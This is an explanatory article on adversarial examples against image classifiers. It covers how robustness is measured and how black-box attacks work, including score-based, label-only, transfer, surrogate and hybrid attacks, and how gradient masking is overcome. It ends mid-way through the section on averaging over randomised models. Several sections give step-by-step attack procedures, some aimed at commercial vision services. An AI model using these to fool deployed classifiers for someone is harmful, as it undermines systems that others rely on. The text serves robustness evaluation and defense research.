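# How robust image classifiers can be made against black-box attacks, and whether a common test environment can rank defenses fairly

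## Adversarial examples and how robustness is measured

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "cat", "truck" or "panda". Most current classifiers are neural networks trained on large numbers of labelled pictures. For each new image, the network computes one number per class, usually a probability, and predicts the class with the largest number.

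An adversarial example is an image deliberately altered, but only slightly, so that a classifier mislabels it while a person still sees the same object. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, after producing such images for every network they studied. Battista Biggio and colleagues found the same weakness independently that year, according to the US standards agency NIST (2025). The best-known case comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They shifted every colour value in a photograph by the smallest step an 8-bit image can hold, and the network GoogLeNet changed its label from "panda" to "gibbon". The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints the picture with both labels.

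Random noise harms a classifier far less than adversarial changes do. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, that a person could hardly read them, and the classifier still got 51% right. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth as strong reduced its accuracy to zero.

A white-box attacker has the network's parameters and can compute its gradient, which gives the direction in which to change each pixel to raise the network's error. A black-box attacker has neither the parameters nor the gradient and relies on other information, such as the labels the network returns. Adversarial training is a defense that generates adversarial examples against a network during training and trains the network to label them correctly.

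Researchers have proposed many other defenses, but it is hard to tell from their papers which one protects best. Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020) point out in *Beware the Black-Box* that comparisons between papers are not valid when the papers assume different attackers. Even against the same attacker, a defense's result depends on how large a change the attacker may make to an image and on how researchers count failures.

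### The perturbation budget

With no limit at all, an attacker could swap the cat for a dog, and the new label would be correct. Papers therefore set a perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), which is the largest change an attacker may make. Let δ₁, …, δₙ be the differences between the altered image and the original, one for each colour value. The two usual limits are:

- l-infinity: the largest |δᵢ| is at most ε
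- l2: √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²) is at most ε

The l-infinity limit caps the change to each pixel value separately, so the attacker can change all of them at once. The l2 limit caps the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, so the attacker can spread the change thinly or concentrate it on a few pixels.

An 8-bit image stores the red, green and blue of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Classifiers usually work with these numbers rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so one step is 1/255. Under an l-infinity budget of 8/255, an attack can change a stored value of 120 to anything from 112 to 128, a shift of up to about 3% of the brightness range. Under 4/255, the limits are 116 and 124, a shift of up to about 1.6%.

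The experiments repeatedly use three collections of photographs. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, with 10,000 reserved for testing, according to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*. ImageNet is much larger and is organised by the nouns in the WordNet dictionary, with hundreds or thousands of images for each noun, according to the repository entry *Tiny Imagenet(Stanford CS231N)* (2024). Tiny ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet with 200 classes, typically 500 training images per class, and images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, according to galilai-group's *Tiny ImageNet* page.

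The usual budgets are 8/255 in l-infinity and 0.5 in l2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in l-infinity for ImageNet. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses these values in its public ranking of defended classifiers. A score under one CIFAR-10 budget cannot replace a score under the other, because the two budgets allow very different changes to an image. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 colour values, so an attacker who changes every one by 8/255 covers an l2 distance of about 1.74, more than three times the l2 budget. The l2 budget also lets an attacker change a single value by half the brightness range, which the l-infinity budget forbids.

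Even when each input value can change by at most 3%, the small changes can add up to a large effect. Goodfellow and colleagues explained this with a linear classifier, which multiplies each input value by a weight and sums the results. If the attacker raises every value that has a positive weight by ε and lowers every value that has a negative weight by ε, the sum grows by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of values. For a CIFAR-10 image and a budget of 8/255, that is about 96 times the average weight size. Random changes would mostly cancel out. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough to be vulnerable in the same way.

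The budget has to be small enough that the true label cannot change, or an apparent error by the classifier may not be a real one. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) note in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that an attacker with an l-infinity budget of 0.5 can turn any image solid grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. They also concede that these limits match real threats poorly, since a real attacker doesn't have to stay within 8/255. They argue for using them anyway because a classifier that fails under tiny changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones. A good score is therefore necessary for security but far from sufficient.

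### Three measures and how to convert between them

Suppose a test set has N images, each with a known true label. Then:

- clean accuracy = (images labelled correctly) ÷ N
- robust accuracy at ε = (images labelled correctly under every change within ε) ÷ N
- attack success rate = (images labelled correctly at first but wrongly after the attack) ÷ (images labelled correctly at first)

The budget allows leaving the image unchanged, so an image that the classifier already gets wrong is never robust. Robust accuracy therefore cannot exceed clean accuracy. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) observes that the two are equal at ε = 0.

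The attack success rate has a different denominator, and this causes a good deal of confusion. The formula above is the one that Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, use for untargeted attacks, where any wrong label will do. For targeted attacks, where the attacker wants one particular wrong label, they divide by all N images. To get from the untargeted rate to the share of all images that survive an attack, multiply:

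accuracy under attack = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

Attack success rate equals 1 − (accuracy under attack ÷ clean accuracy), assuming that images the classifier got wrong before the attack still count as wrong. With a clean accuracy of 90% and an attack success rate of 30%, accuracy under attack is 90% × (1 − 0.30) = 63%. It would be 70% only if clean accuracy were 100%.

The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. Suppose one defense has 95% clean accuracy and a 40% attack success rate, and another has 80% clean accuracy and a 30% attack success rate. The second looks safer by attack success rate, but the first has slightly higher accuracy under attack (57% against 56%) because the second already misclassified a fifth of the images before the attack.

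Attack success rates can't be compared fairly when they are calculated over different sets of images. DEEPSEC, an early platform for comparing attacks and defenses, reported a success rate of 39% for an attack called LLC against one defense, but only 16.3% for the stronger attack ILLC. In *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis*, Carlini (2019) explained that the first figure covered only the 134 images on which LLC had already fooled an undefended model, while the second covered all 1,000. LLC had fooled the defended model on about 52 images and ILLC on 163.

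### Why robust accuracy comes as a range

By definition, robust accuracy requires checking every change within the budget. At 8/255, each colour value has up to 17 possible settings, from eight steps down to eight steps up, so a single CIFAR-10 image has up to 17 to the power 3,072 permitted versions, a number with more than 3,700 digits. Nobody can try them all, and no known shortcut works in general. Brau and colleagues cite a proof by Guy Katz and colleagues that exact checking is NP-complete for networks built from ReLUs, a very common component. No known algorithm for NP-complete problems stays fast as the problem grows.

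Although robustness is hard to compute exactly in general, *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) does so for some small MNIST networks. For every test image, its method produced either an adversarial example or a proof that none existed. For larger networks, researchers settle for bounds, which they can get in two ways.

The share of images that a model still classifies correctly under an attack is an upper bound on its robust accuracy. A successful attack shows that an image is not robust, but a failed one may mean either that the image is robust or that the attack was too weak to find a change that works. A better attack can therefore only lower the bound.

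A certificate gives a lower bound. It is a mathematical proof, for one image, that no change within the budget alters the label, and the share of images that are both correctly labelled and certified is the least that robust accuracy can be. Failure is ambiguous here too: as the survey *SoK* (2020) explains, an image without a certificate may not be robust, or the method of proof may be too loose to show that it is. Putting the two together:

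certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

How close the upper bound is to the true robustness depends on how thorough the attack is. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, attacked an undefended ImageNet classifier, a ResNet-50, with a white-box method that follows the gradient in small steps. At a budget of 4/255, the median image was misclassified after three steps. For defended classifiers, they report that most of the images the attack eventually fools are also misclassified early, but some take thousands of steps. Stopping an attack early can therefore give an accurate result for the undefended model but overstate the robustness of the defended one, which biases the comparison between them.

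### Combining several attacks

Evaluators usually run more than one attack and must combine the results into one score. Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 images correctly. Attack A flips 200 of these to a wrong label and attack B flips 150, with 100 images in both groups. Together the attacks flip 200 + 150 − 100 = 250 images, which leaves 650 still labeled correctly.

| | Images flipped | Still correct | Accuracy | Attack success rate |
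|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 900 | 90% | – |
| Attack A | 200 | 700 | 70% | 22.2% |
| Attack B | 150 | 750 | 75% | 16.7% |
| Average of A and B | – | – | 72.5% | 19.4% |
| Whichever works on each image | 250 | 650 | 65% | 27.8% |

Robust accuracy is at most 65%, because 350 of the 1,000 images have a known input within the budget that the classifier gets wrong. The 72.5% average is the expected accuracy against an attacker who picks A or B at random for each image and never checks the result, so it isn't a useful bound. Adding a third attack that changes no predictions would raise the average to 78.3%, although the classifier would be just as weak. The per-image score would stay at 65%, and no additional attack can raise it.

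Reporting the single most damaging attack, here A with 70%, is better but still overstates robustness. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, gave an extreme example. If 1,000 attacks each fool the classifier on a different one of 1,000 images, every attack on its own leaves accuracy at 99.9%, even though no image is safe. He recommended choosing the best attack for each image before averaging over images, a procedure he called attack bundling. Carlini and colleagues included the same rule in their evaluation checklist.

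Averaging can also rank the wrong defense first. DEEPSEC highlighted the defense NAT for having the highest average security on CIFAR-10. Carlini objected that earlier attacks had already reduced NAT's accuracy below that of another form of adversarial training.

Per-image scoring assumes an attacker who can try several attacks on an image and see which one works. A black-box attacker who can query the classifier can do this, as Goodfellow notes, unless the service bans accounts that seem to be probing it. An attacker without query access has to choose an attack without seeing whether it works. If that attacker always uses attack A, the classifier in the example keeps 70% accuracy. Its robust accuracy is still no higher than 65%, because robust accuracy depends on which adversarial examples exist, not on who can find them. A defense can therefore hold up well against a particular black-box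 attacker and still have low robust accuracy.

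## What a black-box attacker can do

Black-box attackers differ greatly in the information they have. Some see the probability that the model gives to every class, and others see only the winning label. Still others never query the model and work from a copy of its training data. A defense that stops one of these attackers may do little against another, so a claim of black-box robustness means little without a description of the attacker.

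### Kinds of access

An attacker queries a model by sending it an image and reading the reply. The most informative replies give a score for every class, usually a probability. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) studied attackers who get less than that. At the time, Google's Cloud Vision service returned scores for only some of the top classes, and the scores did not add up to one. Google Photos labelled pictures without giving any scores.

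Queries also take time and money. Clarifai, a company that sells image recognition, charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500, so an attack with a million queries cost about $2,400. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019) add in *HopSkipJumpAttack* that Google's service accepted 1,800 requests a minute, and that an operator may treat a burst of very similar images as fraud.

Training data is a separate resource. An attacker who has it can train a surrogate model, compute adversarial examples on the surrogate with white-box methods, and try them on the target. The table shows what each attack needs. All rows except the last follow Mahmood and colleagues.

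| Attack | Training data or surrogates | Labels from queries | Scores from queries | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Score-based (NES, Square Attack) | no | yes | yes | no |
| Decision-based (Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump) | no | yes | no | no |
| Transfer | yes | no | no | no |
| Adaptive surrogate | yes | yes | no | no |
| Hybrid (BASES, TREMBA) | yes | yes | yes | no |

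Only some pairs of attackers in these rows can be ranked by strength. A score-based attacker can do everything a decision-based attacker can, because the scores also show which label the model chose. But an attacker who can make a million queries without having any data is neither stronger nor weaker than one who has all the data but can't query the model.

### Attacks that read scores

An attacker who can see the model's scores can estimate the gradient instead of computing it. The simplest way is to query the model twice for each colour value, once with the value raised by a small amount h and once with it lowered by h. The difference between the two scores, divided by 2h, approximates the slope for that value. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so one estimate of the full gradient takes 2 × 3,072 = 6,144 queries, and an attack with ten gradient steps takes 61,440. For an ImageNet picture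 of 299 by 299 pixels, a single estimate takes 536,406 queries.

Ilyas and colleagues cut this cost by probing random directions, a method called NES (natural evolution strategies). Let P(x) be the model's probability for the class the attacker cares about. The attacker draws m random vectors u₁, …, uₘ, each with one Gaussian random number per colour value, and computes

ĝ = (1 / 2mσ) × Σ [P(x + σuᵢ) − P(x − σuᵢ)] uᵢ

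where the sum runs over the m vectors and σ is a small number (0.001 in their experiments). Each pair of queries measures how P changes along one direction. If P rises along uᵢ, the estimate moves toward uᵢ in proportion to the rise, and if P falls, it moves the other way. A targeted attack then goes as follows:

1. Estimate ĝ at the current image, with P as the probability of the target class. Ilyas and colleagues used 50 sampled points per estimate.
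2. Move every colour value a small step up or down, according to the sign of ĝ at that value.
3. Clip any value that has moved more than ε from the original.
4. Repeat until the model returns the target class.

A gradient estimate from 50 queries is mostly noise, because 50 queries are too few to measure 3,072 slopes. It still works because the attacker needs only a direction that helps. With 25 random directions (two queries each) in 3,072 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is about √(25/3,072), or 0.09. As long as the model is roughly linear nearby, a step along the estimate therefore gains about 9% as much as an equally long step along the true gradient. The estimate takes less than 1% as many queries as measuring the full gradient, so the attacker gains about eleven times as much per query.

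Against an undefended ImageNet classifier, with a budget of 0.05 (about 13/255), this attack reached the chosen target class for 99.2% of images, with a median of 11,550 queries. When the attacker could see only the top class and its score, success fell to 93.6% and the median rose to 49,624 queries. Ilyas and colleagues also used the partial-score version to make Cloud Vision label a picture of skiers "dog", with a budget of 0.1. *NATTACK* (2019) reports that the performance of NES varied from one target network to another, probably because its estimates are unstable when the scores do not change smoothly with the image.

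Another way to use scores is to skip the gradient altogether, propose a random change and keep it if it helps. This is random search, and Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, made it very efficient with a good choice of changes. For an l-infinity budget, the procedure is:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, raise or lower each colour channel by the full ε, at random.
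2. Pick a square at a random position. For each colour channel, choose at random whether the whole square should sit ε above the original image or ε below it.
3. Query the model and compute the margin, which is the score of the true class minus the highest other score. Keep the change if the margin fell, and otherwise undo it.
4. Repeat with smaller and smaller squares until the margin drops below zero, at which point the label has changed.

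Andriushchenko and colleagues chose a setting for ImageNet in which the first squares cover 5% of the pixels. On a 32 × 32 image, such a square would be 7 pixels wide.

The shape of the change matters because most image classifiers begin with convolutional filters, which respond to small square patches of the image. A change affects a filter most when it covers the filter's whole patch. If the attacker may change 36 pixels and the filters are 3 × 3, a 6 × 6 square covers 16 filter positions completely, a 12 × 3 rectangle covers 10, and scattered pixels may cover none. This matches experiments on an undefended ResNet-50 with a budget of 0.05, where squares with one sign per colour channel took the fewest queries, 73 on average. Rectangles with one sign per channel took 93, squares in which every pixel got its own random sign took 153, and randomly scattered pixels took 401.

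Random search needs fewer queries because it does not use separate queries to gather information before each step. NES uses 50 queries to choose each step, while every query in Square Attack tests a complete candidate that already uses almost the whole perturbation budget. On the same ResNet-50, an improved gradient-estimation attack called Bandits needed 727 queries on average, and SignHunter, which estimates only the signs of the gradient, needed 129. On VGG-16, an older ImageNet network, Square Attack's median was one query, so its initial stripes alone fooled the network on at least half of the images the attack could fool. These results are all for untargeted attacks on undefended networks, at a perturbation budget more than three times the usual 4/255, so they are weak evidence about defended models.

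Square Attack doesn't use gradients, so it can also succeed where misleading gradients cause a white-box attack to fail. On one adversarially trained MNIST network with an l2 budget of 2.5, a white-box attack with 100 random restarts reduced accuracy to 36.0%, while a single run of Square Attack reduced it to 2.4%. Croce and Hein later made Square Attack the only black-box attack in AutoAttack, a widely used standard test that also contains three white-box attacks.

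### Attacks that see only labels

Without scores, an attacker who starts from the original image learns almost nothing, because nearly all small changes leave the label the same. One way around this is to estimate a score from the labels. Ilyas and colleagues started from a picture of the target class, queried 50 slightly noisy copies of it, and measured how consistently the classifier gave them the target label. They then ran NES on that measure while moving the picture toward the original. The attack succeeded on 90% of 100 test images, but it took a median of 2.7 million queries, more than 200 times as many as with full scores.

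Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, turned the problem around. Their Boundary Attack starts from an image that the model already gets wrong, such as random noise, and brings it closer and closer to the original while the label stays wrong. Each round has two moves:

1. Take a random step sideways, at a constant distance from the original, and query the model. If the label becomes correct, discard the step.
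2. If the label is still wrong, take a small step toward the original and query again. Keep the new image only if the label is still wrong.

The attack moves the image in random steps along the class boundary, the surface where the model's label changes, and adjusts the step sizes as it goes. Over short distances the boundary is nearly flat, so about half of all sideways steps should land on the wrong-label side. If far fewer do, the steps are too long, and the attack shortens them. It stops when even tiny steps toward the original image restore the correct label.

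Brendel and colleagues attacked an undefended ResNet-50, and their final changes were about as small as those from the best white-box attacks of the time. The attack took about 1.2 million queries per image, whereas DeepFool, a white-box attack, needed 44 passes through the network. However, the changes became hard to see long before the attack had finished. The team also attacked Clarifai's models for recognising brands and celebrities, using only the returned name. They succeeded on their sample images, though some of the results had slightly noticeable noise.

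Boundary Attack discards every sideways step that fails, yet a failed step also carries information about where the boundary lies. HopSkipJump, the attack by Chen and colleagues, uses both outcomes:

1. Blend the current wrong-label image with the original and find the boundary by binary search. Each query halves the remaining interval.
2. At the boundary, try B small random steps u₁, …, u_B. Let φᵢ be +1 if the step gives a wrong label and −1 if it gives the correct one, and compute the average (1/B) × Σ φᵢuᵢ.
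3. Move in the direction of that average. If the new image has the correct label, halve the step until the label is wrong again. Then return to the binary search.

The average in step 2 points away from the correct-label side, roughly at right angles to the boundary. Chen and colleagues prove that at the boundary, the average approaches the true gradient direction as the test steps shrink, so the attacker recovers a gradient direction from yes-or-no answers. In practice, the binary search stops slightly off the boundary, so more steps land on one side than on the other. The attack subtracts the mean of the φᵢ to reduce the resulting noise. The attack starts with B = 100 and raises B as it gets closer.

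Chen and colleagues compared the two attacks on an undefended CIFAR-10 network. These are the median l2 distances from the original image after a given number of queries:

| Queries | Boundary Attack | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.78 | 0.56 |
| 5,000 | 2.34 | 0.21 |
| 20,000 | 0.27 | 0.13 |

The usual l2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5. Within 5,000 queries, HopSkipJump finds adversarial examples inside that budget for more than half of the images, while Boundary Attack's median distance is still more than four times the budget. Targeted attacks remain much harder. On ImageNet, HopSkipJump's median distance after 20,000 queries was 0.84 for untargeted attacks and 10.95 for targeted ones.

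Later work relies less on binary search. *ADBA* (2024) can tell which of two directions is better without finding the exact distance to the boundary along each. It tests both at the same approximate distance, and if only one fools the model, that direction is better. This takes fewer queries than two exact searches.

### Attacks that transfer from a surrogate

A transfer attack sends no queries while it computes the adversarial image. The basic method takes repeated gradient steps on the surrogate, where the gradient is available. Let L(x) be the surrogate's loss, a number that grows as its answer gets worse, and let ∇L(x) be the gradient. Each step is

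xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α × sign(∇L(xₜ)))

where α is the step size and "clip" pulls every value back to within ε of the original. This fools the surrogate almost every time, but it tends to exploit quirks that the target does not share.

Momentum reduces the problem. The attacker replaces the current gradient with a running total,

gₜ₊₁ = μ × gₜ + ∇L(xₜ) / ‖∇L(xₜ)‖₁

and steps along the sign of gₜ₊₁. Here ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values, which puts the gradients on a common scale, and μ sets how much of the past to keep. Directions that recur from step to step add up, and directions that appear once fade.

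Input variation serves the same purpose. Before computing each gradient, the attacker randomly resizes the image and pads it back to full size, so the change has to work on many versions of the image and cannot depend on how the surrogate treats exact pixel positions.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, measured the effect of each addition in a common setup. They computed the attacks on a ResNet-50 with a budget of 16/255 and tested them on 13 models, five of which have defenses. The table gives the percentage of adversarial images that each model mislabelled. ViT and Swin are transformers, a design quite different from ResNet-50's.

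| Attack | ResNet-50 (the surrogate) | VGG-16 | ViT | Swin | Average of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large gradient step | 49.2 | 54.6 | 11.9 | 19.4 | 30.3 |
| Ten small steps | 99.6 | 36.5 | 7.5 | 15.7 | 27.7 |
| Ten steps with momentum | 99.9 | 57.9 | 14.5 | 28.1 | 38.3 |
| Momentum and random resizing | 98.7 | 71.0 | 27.5 | 45.3 | 49.6 |

Going from one step to ten doubles the success rate on the surrogate but lowers it on the three other models shown, which is a clear sign of overfitting. A third remedy is to attack several surrogates at once. Compared with using momentum on ResNet-50 alone, averaging over four convolutional networks raised Wang and colleagues' success rate from 14.5% to 32.2% on ViT and from 28.1% to 65.3% on Swin.

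Why should a change computed on one network fool another at all? Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, list ten explanations from the literature. Several of the main ones come down to different networks learning similar things:

- **Linearity.** If networks behave almost linearly and learn similar weights for the same task, the change that adds up to a large effect in one adds up in another. This extends the argument of Goodfellow and colleagues about why adversarial examples exist.
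- **Similar boundaries.** Networks trained for the same task draw the lines between classes in similar places, so a change that crosses a line in one often crosses it in another.
- **Similar gradients.** Transfer improves when the gradients of surrogate and target point in similar directions and when the loss changes smoothly around the image.
- **Shared subspaces.** Adversarial examples fill large connected regions, and the regions of two models can overlap.
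- **Non-robust features.** Images contain patterns that help to predict the label but that a tiny change can reverse. Networks trained on similar data pick up the same patterns and so fail together.

These accounts are compatible and help explain why the techniques above work. Momentum and random resizing favour changes that do not depend on one exact gradient, which makes the changes more likely to lie in a region that the target shares. But Djilani and colleagues point out that much of the evidence comes from easy tests. The experiments behind the gradient explanation used MNIST, an l2 budget of 1 and no defended target. The explanations may therefore describe transfer between ordinary networks better than transfer to defended ones.

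Targeted transfer is harder than untargeted transfer because the change has to produce the same wrong answer in both models. Ilyas and colleagues cite an earlier attack on Clarifai in which only 18% of targeted examples transferred, even though the attackers used several surrogates.

### The adaptive surrogate attack

A surrogate trained on the original data imitates an ordinary classifier, not the defended one. If a defense changes where the class boundaries lie, the surrogate will not show it. Mahmood and colleagues use an attack that corrects for this with label queries:

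1. Take the training images, or whatever share of them the attacker has, and throw away their labels.
2. Send each image to the defended model and record the label it returns.
3. Train a surrogate on the images with these new labels.
4. Run a white-box attack on the surrogate.
5. Submit the resulting adversarial images to the defended model.

An attacker with too few images can generate artificial ones and label them in the same way. The attacker relabels images so that the surrogate copies the defended model's behaviour, including its mistakes, which should make more of the adversarial examples fool the defended model too.

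Labelling all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images once takes 50,000 queries, or about 28 minutes at 1,800 queries a minute. After that, unlike in the query attacks, the attacker can attack any number of images without querying the model again. The queries are also ordinary photographs, so an operator looking for bursts of near-identical images would have little to notice.

The surrogate may not be good enough. Brendel and colleagues objected in 2017 that the version of the attack that uses artificial images had worked on simple data such as MNIST, but nobody had shown that it worked on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. An attacker with the real training data avoids part of this difficulty, so the amount of data is a natural measure of the attacker's strength. Mahmood and colleagues vary this amount from 1% to 100% of the training set.

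### Hybrids

The adaptive surrogate attack queries the model before it computes any adversarial image. Hybrid attacks keep querying during the computation and use surrogates to reduce the number of queries they need.

Djilani and colleagues describe BASES as an attack that uses several surrogates and adjusts the weight given to each according to the target's replies. The attacker computes an adversarial image against the weighted group and sends it to the target. If the image fails, the attacker uses the reply to check whether a change in the weights has brought the target closer to an error, then computes a new image with better weights. The attacker therefore uses queries to search over one number per surrogate, which for ten surrogates means ten numbers instead of the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image.

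TREMBA also shrinks the search, but with a learned generator. The attacker first uses surrogates to train this generator, a network that turns a short list of numbers, called a code, into a change to the image. Training favors changes that fool the surrogates, so most codes produce promising candidates. The attacker then queries the target to find a code that fools it. If the code had 100 numbers, even the simple method of testing one number at a time would need only 200 queries per gradient estimate, compared with 6,144 for the full image.

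Both attacks depend on the surrogates having something in common with the target. If no weighted combination, or no code, produces a change that fools the target, more queries will not help. Square Attack does not have this limit because its random squares do not depend on any other model.

### Which attacks lead

The broadest comparison of query attacks is *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), which put 59 attacks from 2017 to 2023 into one codebase and ran 14,950 evaluations on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Hybrid attacks, which use a surrogate model to guide their queries, performed best. When the attacker could see the classifier's scores, MCG was the best attack, closely followed by PRGF. When the attacker could see only labels, CISA, which takes approximate gradients from the surrogate, had the highest success rate and the lowest average number of queries in all four settings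 (targeted and untargeted, under l2 and l-infinity). Square Attack remained the best of the score-based attacks that rely on random search alone. The ranking stops in 2023, so it leaves out ADBA.

The number of queries an attack needs also depends on the model and the images. Zheng and colleagues found that two newer designs, ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/16, were harder to attack with queries than ResNet-50 and VGG-19, and that images far from the class boundary took more queries whichever attack they used.

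Transfer attacks have improved faster. SIA, which cuts the image into blocks and transforms each block differently, was the best untargeted attack in the comparison by Zheng and colleagues. In the 2026 comparison by Wang and colleagues, it ranks only sixth among attacks that transform the input, with an average success rate of 71.1%. OPS, which combines many transformations with random changes to the image and accumulates the gradients, leads with 91.2%. On ViT it succeeds 90.6% of the time, compared with 14.5% for momentum alone. DRA, which first fine-tunes the surrogate so that its gradients follow the data distribution more closely, is second with 86.4%. The best targeted attack that transforms the input averages 56.6%.

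These averages include the surrogate itself, on which nearly every attack succeeds. The success rate also counts images that a model mislabelled before the attack, unlike the definition that counts only correctly labelled images. The budget of 16/255 is four times the usual one for ImageNet. Wang and colleagues give most attacks ten steps, but some attacks compute many gradients per step, so the comparison does not hold computing time equal.

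Even so, a common setup showed that several newer attacks did worse than older ones, which the separate papers had not revealed. VMI-FGSM, which steadies the gradient by sampling around the current image, averaged 52.7%, while the later AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM reached 36.3% and 39.9%. Wang and colleagues blame unfair comparisons, in which papers left out strong earlier attacks. Testing a defense only against the latest published attack may therefore mean using a fairly weak one.

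### What "strong" should mean

Calling a black-box attacker strong is informative only if the description also states what the attacker can access, how many queries it can make, how good its surrogate models are and whether it adapts to the defense. Access determines which attacks are possible. The most capable black-box attacker has the model's output scores, the training data and good surrogate models. A defense that withstands only attackers that cannot query the model has passed a much easier test.

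The query limit alone can decide the result. An evaluator who stopped Boundary Attack after 1,000 queries would conclude that the undefended CIFAR-10 network was robust on at least half of the images, but the same attack brings most of them within the perturbation budget by 20,000 queries. The limit therefore has to suit the attack. A good check is whether the attack beats an undefended model under the same limit.

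A surrogate's quality depends on how it was trained as well as on its accuracy on clean images. Zheng et al. and Djilani et al. both found that adversarial examples transfer better when the surrogate and target had the same kind of training. An ordinary surrogate is therefore a weak choice against an adversarially trained target, and Djilani et al. raised success rates by switching to robust surrogates.

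Adaptation is the hardest of the four to standardise. An attack that relies on single replies can fail against a model that adds random noise, but an attacker who knows about the noise can repeat each query and average the replies. Relabelling the training data adapts the surrogate automatically and works the same way for every defense, so it is practical for comparing many defenses. But the surrogate learns only from the labels that the defended model returns for ordinary images, and an attacker who studies how a particular defense works may find a weakness that those labels don't reveal.

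## Real robustness and defenses that only make attacks fail

A white-box attacker, who has the model's parameters, can also do everything a black-box attacker can, such as send queries or train a surrogate. A defense that withstands white-box attackers should therefore withstand black-box ones. Yet some published defenses scored better in white-box tests than in black-box tests.

Thermometer encoding, which Jacob Buckman and colleagues proposed in 2018, seemed more robust than it was because it made attacks fail. It replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros that fills up like a thermometer, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Together with adversarial training, it kept 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a white-box attack with a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255). Adversarial examples that Buckman's team transferred from another adversarially trained model reduced accuracy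 to 67%. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner took the greater success of the transferred examples as a sign that the white-box attack was not working properly. They wrote a better white-box attack, which reduced accuracy to 30%.

A black-box attack can succeed where white-box attacks fail, which seems puzzling if we confuse an attacker with an attack. "White-box" describes what the attacker has access to. A white-box attacker can also use any black-box attack, so their best attack is at least as good as the best black-box one. But a paper reports the results of only a few particular attacks. Most white-box attacks follow the gradient, so they fail if the gradient is useless, while an attack that doesn't need the gradient can still succeed.

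*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) gives a minimal example of a defense that only makes attacks fail, which is to round the output scores of any undefended network very finely. The labels stay practically the same, but the gradient becomes zero or undefined everywhere, so a simple gradient attack fails. An attacker can still recover the slope by comparing the scores at two slightly different inputs.

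### Gradient masking and how attackers get around it

Gradient masking is the general term for gradient-based attacks failing even though adversarial examples still exist within the budget. Masking can be accidental, but when the design of the defense makes it inevitable, Athalye and colleagues call it "obfuscated gradients."

Zero gradients often come from overconfidence. Attacks usually try to raise the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true class. With two classes, the gradient of this loss is proportional to 1/(1 + eᵍ), where g is the gap between the two raw scores. At a gap of 5, this factor is about 0.007. Multiplying all scores by 22 leaves every predicted label the same, but it raises the gap to 110 and shrinks the factor to about 10⁻⁴⁸. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds a number that small to zero.

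Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found this in a published CIFAR-10 model, and dividing its scores by a constant was enough to make the attack work again. They also proposed a loss that ignores scale, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(score of the true class − highest other score) ÷ (highest score − third-highest score)

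Multiplying every score by the same number leaves the fraction unchanged, because the top and bottom scale equally. Zero gradients also occur in networks with no designed defense. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports them in ordinary trained networks that read marks on ballots, and overcomes them with a modified DLR loss.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because part of the model is not smooth. Thermometer encoding is a staircase: flat almost everywhere, with sudden jumps. Athalye and colleagues answer with BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation), which works like this:

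1. Run the image through the real defended model, staircase included, and compute the loss.
2. Work backward through the layers to get the gradient, but at the staircase use the slope of a smooth function that has roughly the same output.
3. Take a step along the resulting gradient and repeat.

If the part without a usable gradient is a filter that cleans up the image before classification, its output is close to its input, so the attacker can treat its slope as 1. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack needs more iterations, but it still leads to an adversarial example. Using the smooth function in step 1 as well worked much worse or not at all, because the attacker is then attacking a different model.

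The attacker can also train a network as the approximation. *Keep It Real* (2025) tests defenses that compress and reconstruct an image before classification. The Hyperprior defense did well when the attack computed gradients through it, but failed against black-box attacks and against BPDA with a trained network. Models that reconstruct more realistic images lost only a little accuracy under the same adaptive attacks, so masking does not explain the robustness of every defense of this type.

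Random gradients arise when the model changes its own computation, or the image, at random on each run. A single gradient then describes one random version of the model. The remedy is EOT (expectation over transformation), which averages over n runs:

ĝ = (1/n) × Σ ∇L(x; rᵢ)

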